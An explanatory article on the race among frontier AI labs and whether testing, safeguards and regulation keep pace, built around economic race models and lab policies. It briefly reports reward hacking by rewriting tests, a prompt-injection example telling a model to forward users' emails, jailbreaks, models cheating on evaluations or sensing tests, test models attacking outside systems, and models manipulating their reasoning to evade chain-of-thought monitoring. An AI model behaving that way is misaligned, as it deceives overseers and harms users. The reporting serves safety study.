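# The capability race between frontier AI labs and the argument that it outpaces safety

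## What the labs are improving, and what safety infrastructure is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In late 2026 the leading labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with SpaceXAI, Meta and several Chinese developers some months behind. The labs compete on what their models can do. Labs, governments and outside groups have also built safety infrastructure, which consists of the tests, safeguards, monitoring, security, incident reporting, outside audits and laws meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. People disagree about whether this infrastructure is keeping up with the models.

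In this debate, "capability" means only what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. A model might be able to break into a company's network and still refuse every request to do so.

### How labs make a frontier model

Nearly all frontier models start as large language models. The developer trains a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights, on a vast quantity of text. Software first splits the text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The network repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model its grasp of language, facts and programming, and it requires a large number of chips. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in its largest training run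 to date, using more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A pre-trained model can continue a text, but it is not yet very good at carrying out tasks. Developers train it to do so with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or another model. Axios reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. A known hazard of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, where the model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes.

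Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation after training. The model writes out intermediate working before it replies, and more working takes longer and costs more money. Customers usually control this through an "effort" setting. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the trade-off for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At high effort, Neon matched the 60 points that an earlier model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had scored on the firm's combined index, at less than half of Carbon's $7.76 per task. At the next setting up, Neon scored 61 and cost $6.44 per task, so one extra point raised the cost by more than 60%. More effort doesn't always help. On one test of visual reasoning, Neon scored 28.0% at the top setting and 33.4% at the one below it.

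### How a lab divides its computing power

All of this work draws on the same stock of chips, and a chip used for one job is unavailable for the others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a frontier lab, divides that stock among three uses. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research covers training stronger models and experimenting to find better methods. Safety research covers alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

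In Gan's main scenario the lab puts half its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and the remaining 45% into serving customers. These shares are assumptions for a worked example, which leans on the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and nobody should read them as measurements of a real lab. The model's equation for progress is still useful for seeing what the division does:

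$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\dot{F}$ is the speed at which capability $F$ rises, $K$ is the lab's total computing power and $x$ is the share that goes to capability research. Gan sets $\varepsilon$ to one half, so a lab that quadruples its research computing doubles its research speed. The term $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research when the lab's own models are at level $F$. It rises with $F$ because of AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. In the scenario, a given amount of computing produces research ten times as fast at the end of the modelled period as at the start.

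Total computing power also doubles every six months in the scenario, so any use that keeps a constant share of it gets four times as much after a year. How much the added computing would help safety research is an open question. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the danger from every later model, and notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research adds.

Labs also make choices within each use. Fortune (2026), citing other outlets, reported that Google shifted researchers' time and computing power towards coding ability during 2026. Co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that improves itself.

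### Four kinds of gain

Progress is most visible in benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions, some with images, at the edge of expert knowledge in many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

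"With tools" means the model could search the web and run code while answering. This accounts for some of the rise, but probably not much. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's testing of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Because people discuss the exam online, a model with web access might find answers there. Anthropic therefore blocked known pages about the exam and had a second model read the transcripts and flag answers that seemed to come from such pages. Confirmed cases counted as wrong.

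As scores approach the maximum, a benchmark can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reported a score of 98% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. This limitation is one reason for measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score so that models from different years can be compared.

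Context windows have grown too. A model's context window is the amount of text or other input it can take into account at once. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, takes 200,000 tokens, which Anthropic equates to about 500 pages. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for all four models in the current line-up, or roughly 2,500 pages at the same rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, and Astra has one of 1,050,000. Astra's window holds both input and output, and the developer page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, allows at most 922,000 tokens in and 128,000 out. Above 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price. When a job overflows the window, developers use compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version. In the Mythos Preview test, compaction happened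 every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million.

Tools let a model do more than produce text. The model writes a request in a set format, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context window. OpenAI lists ten tools for Astra, including web search, a code interpreter, a command line and computer use, in which the model views images of a screen and issues clicks and keystrokes. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Both times come from OpenAI's simulations. Tools also bring strangers' text into the context window, which creates a risk of prompt injection, where a model follows instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line instructing any visiting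 model to forward the user's emails.

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person checking or directing each step. One rough sign of progress is the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%. Anthropic found in its own testing that Fable 5.2 could run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Researchers also track autonomy by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it can sometimes do. The choice of success rate matters because an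 agent that finishes a job half the time still needs someone to check every result.

### The pace of releases

Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first on 30 September, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced the fourth on 18 November. The company had signalled this pace in July, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of "releasing models almost at a monthly cadence" (9to5Google, 2026). He was then talking about the smaller Flash models, and Fortune counted four of those in 106 days.

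Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July after the US government lifted restrictions on it, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and in the same week SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 and Meta introduced Muse Spark 1.1. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* included Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, in the same month's news. Google added three Gemini models on 21 July, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026), and Willison (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 and a new DeepSeek model among the month's developments. In total, eight developers introduced new models in about a month. OpenAI released Astra at the start of September and its successor in mid-November, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

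The number of releases is a poor measure of progress because some releases are much bigger improvements than others. Neon beat Carbon by one point on the Artificial Analysis index, and its main improvements were that it was cheaper and faster. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index.

### The parts of safety infrastructure

Testing starts before release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, distinguishes safety evaluation, which assesses a system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and likely effects, from red teaming, in which dedicated people look for ways to break or misuse it. Labs do both in-house, and OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to do some of the attacking. Outside testers include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit. Before the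 release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute took only hours to find universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably got past the model's safeguards on cyberattacks. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public launch. METR found that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, complicates all such testing because the model may then behave differently.

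A lab's response to alarming results depends largely on its frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The lab writes and applies the policy itself. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, the company said that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI.

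Labs operate safeguards that limit what users can get out of a released model. Fable 5.2 has automatic filters for risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. In most of Anthropic's own applications, flagged cybersecurity queries go to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to Opus 5. Professionals whose legitimate work the filters hinder can apply for looser settings. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default so that it can check for misuse the filters may have missed.

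Security is also mainly the lab's job, and includes protecting model weights from theft and keeping models contained during testing. Containment became a public issue in the summer of 2026, after models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing accidentally attacked outside systems. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the company had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure and isolated.

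Incident reporting is supposed to warn other organisations when one has an accident. Companies file reports with governments or shared databases. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries' arrangements as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had a relatively stable system for reporting incidents and near misses.

Independent auditors check a developer's practices. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US state law to require such audits every year. Nonprofits also assess the labs, though more loosely, and publish grades for them.

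Laws give labs duties they cannot drop when inconvenient, and governments enforce them. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports with new models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law with Grok 4.5. Governments can also intervene case by case. US officials had OpenAI limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while they assessed the model. Earlier, they directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. In late July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models.

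### Four views

Critics of the race argue that competition pushes capability ahead of the testing, safeguards and oversight meant to contain it. Another criticism is that longer context, more tools and more autonomy make AI systems reach architectural limits sooner. These limits are said to be weaknesses in how a system is built, which more scale or training does not remove. The labs respond that only a company at the frontier can study the strongest models and influence how the industry handles them. Others see capability progress itself as the safety trend to watch, because what models can do determines which harms are possible and how soon.

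## The case that competition pushes capability ahead of safety

The claim that competition pushes capability ahead of safety is mainly economic and doesn't depend on anyone being reckless. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that AI companies that want to be careful may still end up less careful than any of them would like. They described a collective action problem in which every company would do better if all of them held back, but each expects to do better by pressing on.

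1. Capability pays. A stronger model brings a lab revenue, investment and staff, and coming first brings more of each.
2. Safety research pays the lab much less, because most of the benefit goes to others. Rivals can copy published methods, and the public pays nothing for an accident that never happens.
3. A lab bears only part of the harm it risks. A disaster would also hurt rivals and people who never bought anything from the lab, and a company can't lose more than it owns.
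4. Chips, staff and months spent on safety could have gone into speed.
5. So each lab spends less on safety than it would if it could count on its rivals to match it, even when every lab would prefer that all of them spent more.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as far as money goes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described a few unconstrained companies racing for market share and investors' money, and called this a recipe for the worst outcomes. Karpf added that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

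The bonus for coming first is less certain. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that latecomers often do better, since they can free-ride on the leader's research and wait until the regulations are clear. If coming first is worth little, companies have less reason to skimp on safety to move faster. They therefore presented their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. The analysis doesn't depend on the race having an end, though, because a permanent race to stay ahead creates the same pressure as long as several companies are close together.

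Premises 2 and 3 are standard economics. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applied them to frontier labs and found that safety research has high upfront costs and large spillovers to competitors. It also discussed whether the labs are "judgment-proof", meaning they lack the assets to pay for the damage they could cause. Trout works for an AI insurance company and proposes insurance as the remedy, but the analysis of the problem draws on a long literature about other industries.

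Premise 4 requires only that safety work adds less speed than the best other use of the same resources. It can therefore be true even though some safety work also makes a product better.

Some lab leaders accept much of this argument. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can worsen the risks of AI, and that labs must slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, noted that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Premise 5 predicts that competitors will all want a common limit, but these statements are weak evidence for it. Critics of such limits warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits, and a leader who wanted that protection might say the same things.

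### A race between two labs

A small example shows how careful labs can end up racing. Two labs are building the same system, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast lab wins 90% of the time. A win by a careful lab leads to disaster 5% of the time, and a win by a fast lab does so 25% of the time. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both labs.

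Suppose losing is also worth 0. If both labs are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If one switches to fast, it wins 90% of the time and avoids disaster in 75% of its wins, so it can expect 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The lab that stays careful can expect 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. If both are fast, each can expect 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

| This lab | Rival | Payoff if losing is worth 0 | Payoff if losing is worth 0.6 | Chance of disaster |
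|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.475 | 0.76 | 5% |
| Fast | Careful | 0.675 | 0.732 | 23% |
| Careful | Fast | 0.095 | 0.5 | 23% |
| Fast | Fast | 0.375 | 0.6 | 25% |

If losing the race is worth 0 to a lab, it does better by going fast, whether its rival goes fast or is careful. So both labs go fast, and both end up worse off than if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

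Now suppose that losing without a disaster is worth 0.6, perhaps because the loser still has a good business. If its rival is careful, a lab gets 0.76 by staying careful and 0.732 by switching to fast, so it is stable for both to be careful. It is also stable for both to be fast, because a lab that slows down alone drops from 0.6 to 0.5. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to do so. With the other numbers unchanged, it becomes stable for both labs to be careful once losing is worth more than about 0.53. Only when losing is worth more than about 0.93 does a lab do better by being careful whatever its rival does.

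More danger can also make mutual care stable. If losing is again worth 0 but at least 47% of fast wins lead to disaster, neither lab gains by abandoning care while the other remains careful. That threshold is high because the example treats a disaster as no worse than an ordinary loss. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the point more generally. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it makes the essay's version of the race a stag hunt. Labs could then keep an agreement out of self-interest, but each would need good evidence that the other was keeping it.

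### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so any increase in safety reduces a team's lead by the same amount. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster.

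A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. The two cases above have $e = 1$ and $e = 0.4$.

Consider what happens when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is an extra risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety where the gain equals the cost:

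$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{chance of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. With $\mu = 1$ and maximum enmity, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. Reducing enmity to 0.4 lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 50% for five. A higher $\mu$ also lowers the risk, because skill matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

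More surprisingly, information can increase the risk. For two teams with maximum enmity and $\mu = 2$, the formula gives no risk if neither team knows any capabilities. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that finds it is weak will take more risks. If each also knows its rival's, the risk rises to 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

The results on information and the number of teams have exceptions. When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4$, for instance, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

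There is some evidence that people respond to these incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment was an idealised game, so it is better evidence of how the incentives influence people than of how a lab's board would decide.

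### Racing when firms can watch each other

*Racing to the Precipice* gives each team a single choice, whereas real labs can watch each other for years and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that can change speed at any time while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which grows as that capability rises further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

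When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main kind studied, in which firms respond to the current state of the race. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are possible. When the danger is high, even firms that care only about profit don't race without limit. The leader pauses when it gets too far above the threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

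Their result on secrecy is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding between them. The results differ because news that a rival is close is a reason to take risks in a single race, while firms that compete repeatedly can use the same news to check that the other is holding back. The repeated model seems to fit labs that release new models every few weeks better, unless one of them expects a single breakthrough to settle everything.

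In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn about a technology while spending billions to build it.

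### How much of the speed comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effect. It models a future period between the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It treats compute as Gan's model of how a lab divides its chips does. Three labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year lead over both rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from a third to 55%.

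Gan compared how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. For labs under a common rule, this hurdle is simply the discount rate $r$, the cost of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. For a racing lab it is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $\pi$ is the prize's share of industry value and $\kappa$ measures how much an early arrival helps to win it. $N$ multiplies $r$ because each lab counts only one $N$th of the danger its speed adds. The second term comes from the contest for the prize. With three labs the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, which add up to about 8.3% a month, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Gan calls the gap between the hurdles the racing wedge.

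| | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest therefore closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule, or 91% of the gap. The paper's 91% figure depends on the order of the steps. If each lab first counts all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

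The size of the contest effect also depends on the starting risk. The 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment. If the starting risk is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average over both orders is 44%. Below about 12%, the labs would put more than half their compute into capability research even without a prize for coming first, because each still ignores most of the harm to the others. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than those general forecasts, but this leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

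The argument is also partly circular. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model can't show that real labs race for the prize. It does show that if the danger is 75% and the labs know it, discounting and shared harm aren't enough to explain such speed. Labs that thought the danger was much smaller would also move fast.

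Gan lists further limits of the model. Labs can't change their research share or earn money from customers during the race, and their computing power grows whatever they do.

One lab's restraint helps much less than a rule for all labs. When a single lab drops to the coordinated level, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what a rule for all labs would achieve.

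The result on open source is more surprising. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No lab could gain by racing, because none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance a frontier that all of them share, so each would weigh the whole danger against its own benefit from speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams learn how close their rivals are but don't share findings, and this makes them more anxious to stay ahead.

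Real open releases are far from this ideal. Labs publish after a delay, which restores some of the head start, and keep part of their research private. Foreign rivals can use the findings too. Gan also treats catastrophe as a loss of control, so the result leaves out the risk that published methods help people who want to cause harm. The result is therefore not an argument for releasing today's model weights.

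### What slowing down could achieve

Lab leaders have long answered calls for a pause by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. In both of Gan's models, the effect of slowing down depends heavily on how that time is used. Slowing down without learning anything about safety can add risk, because the world spends more months exposed to each dangerous AI model.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examined two promises that a regulator might make: a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, and a one-year limit on any delay so that a rival can't catch up. In the main scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would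 take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

That fits within the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus the year's delay). But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, a regulator can't keep both promises under any rule. A regulator who makes both without knowing how productive safety research is can't know whether it will be able to keep them.

In Gan's preferred plan, the lab first spends a year using all its compute for safety, then follows its original development path. By then its compute has grown enough that the path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the risk is 8%, compared with 75% in the main full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the lab's services over five years, including all of it in the first two years. If safety research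 is as productive as assumed, the initial safety-only period can be cut to 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1%.

These numbers are for a lab that obeys the rule. The model represents the rival only as a deadline, so it omits the incentive to cheat, which the rest of the argument depends on.

### Safety as a selling point and a legal duty

As Askell and colleagues themselves point out, drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts award damages, and regulators set minimum standards. AI companies face all three pressures to some degree.

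Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that labs can even compete on safety, in a "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment. When candidates chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He wrote that after a few had done so, other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He reported that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

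This seems right for harms that buyers can see and suffer themselves. A business whose coding agent deletes its files will look for another supplier. But a buyer can't easily judge the chance that a model will help a stranger build a weapon, and most of the victims wouldn't be customers. Trout makes a similar distinction, arguing that market forces support liability law for product accidents and small risks but do too little about catastrophes that hit outsiders. Amodei's evidence is his own account of hiring, and he concedes that the commercial race to the bottom "is very real". He also accepts that others are most likely to follow Anthropic's example when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

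The legal part of the objection is stronger. According to Askell and colleagues, drug companies probably behave better because regulation, liability and market forces have together made unsafe products expensive for them. Law could do more to make unsafe AI expensive too, at least within one country. But companies can move, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to the bottom is difficult to regulate beyond a state's borders.

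A legal duty to be safe may also fail to slow the race. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan used the model to test a rule requiring every lab to put 25% of its compute into safety research. Racing labs responded by putting the other 75% into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk fell from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk fell to 4%. Making the Accord's audits compulsory would therefore lower the risk in this model, but each lab would still gain by going faster. Amodei's proposals for legislation, published in November, do include speed limits.

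## The labs' case for staying at the frontier

The leading labs don't deny that they are racing, but they argue that a careful company does more good by competing than by dropping out. They give four reasons: a lab that stops alone will lose its place to a less careful one, safety research needs the strongest models, gradual release reveals problems while they are small, and a leading lab can set standards that others adopt. Anthropic makes all four arguments. Google DeepMind's chief executive has made the first, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made versions of the other three.

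### If one lab stops

In its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applies the same reasoning to countries. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that he said in September "We can't pause" because China won't.

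This argument works only if rivals would carry on and are more dangerous than the lab that stopped. In the summer of 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. If Anthropic stopped and its customers went to OpenAI, they would be moving to a lab with a slightly lower grade, but if OpenAI stopped, many of its customers might move to one with a higher grade. So the argument is strongest for the most careful lab, although any lab can make it.

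No frontier lab has stopped for long, so there is little direct evidence of what would happen if one did. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk somewhat, partly because its rivals slow down too. Anthropic fears the opposite. But the labs in the model are all equally careful, so it can't show what happens when a careless lab takes a careful one's place. A pause of several months by a leading lab would be a better test. If its rivals also slowed down, or if it kept its researchers and its influence, the argument for staying at the frontier would look much weaker.

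### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic originally committed to pausing AI development alone if necessary. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped required safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstrips safety procedures.

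Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For AI that could help experts create new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing level of protection to more of the ways people might misuse its models.

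Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

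Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a lab would be most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post published the same day. The first was that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The second was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that the higher levels might require safeguards that no company could build alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead",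 as Semafor reported.

The third reason is an odd one for dropping a promise to pause, because the promise is supposed to apply when a lab can't build the safeguards a model needs. Anthropic answers that pausing while rivals continue could make the world less safe, so the change depends on the argument about careless rivals. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

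The newsletter writer Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic did add new duties, including publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and seeking outside review in some cases. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the report. These rules make it easier to check Anthropic's reasoning, but they don't require it to stop. The episode fits the critics' account of the race well, since the company with the best safety grade weakened its main promise and gave competition as a reason.

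### Research on the strongest models

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well. He said that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) also connects safety methods to advances in capability. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training early AI assistants. Another is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This became possible only once labs had built models that reason in this way. OpenAI now plans to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment.

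This is a good argument for having access to strong models, but a weaker one for building the next model as fast as possible. Amodei himself now uses it to argue for slowing down. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks spending another year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Stronger models can also undermine existing safety methods. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because its models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing out their reasoning. It would count heavily against the labs' case for staying at the frontier if new models made safety methods ineffective faster than they helped researchers invent new ones, or if researchers who had only older or weaker models made a series of important safety advances.

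Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence. He argues that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and guard against dangerous agents, and that there is little time to tighten the security of critical systems. He also warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The defence argument would fail if attackers gained more from each new model than defenders did.

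### Finding problems while they are small

Developers can release models in stages, learn from what goes wrong and fix it before the next stage. Pachocki wants labs to "iteratively build up safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic withheld its most powerful model on safety grounds and later released a version of it, according to The Next Web.

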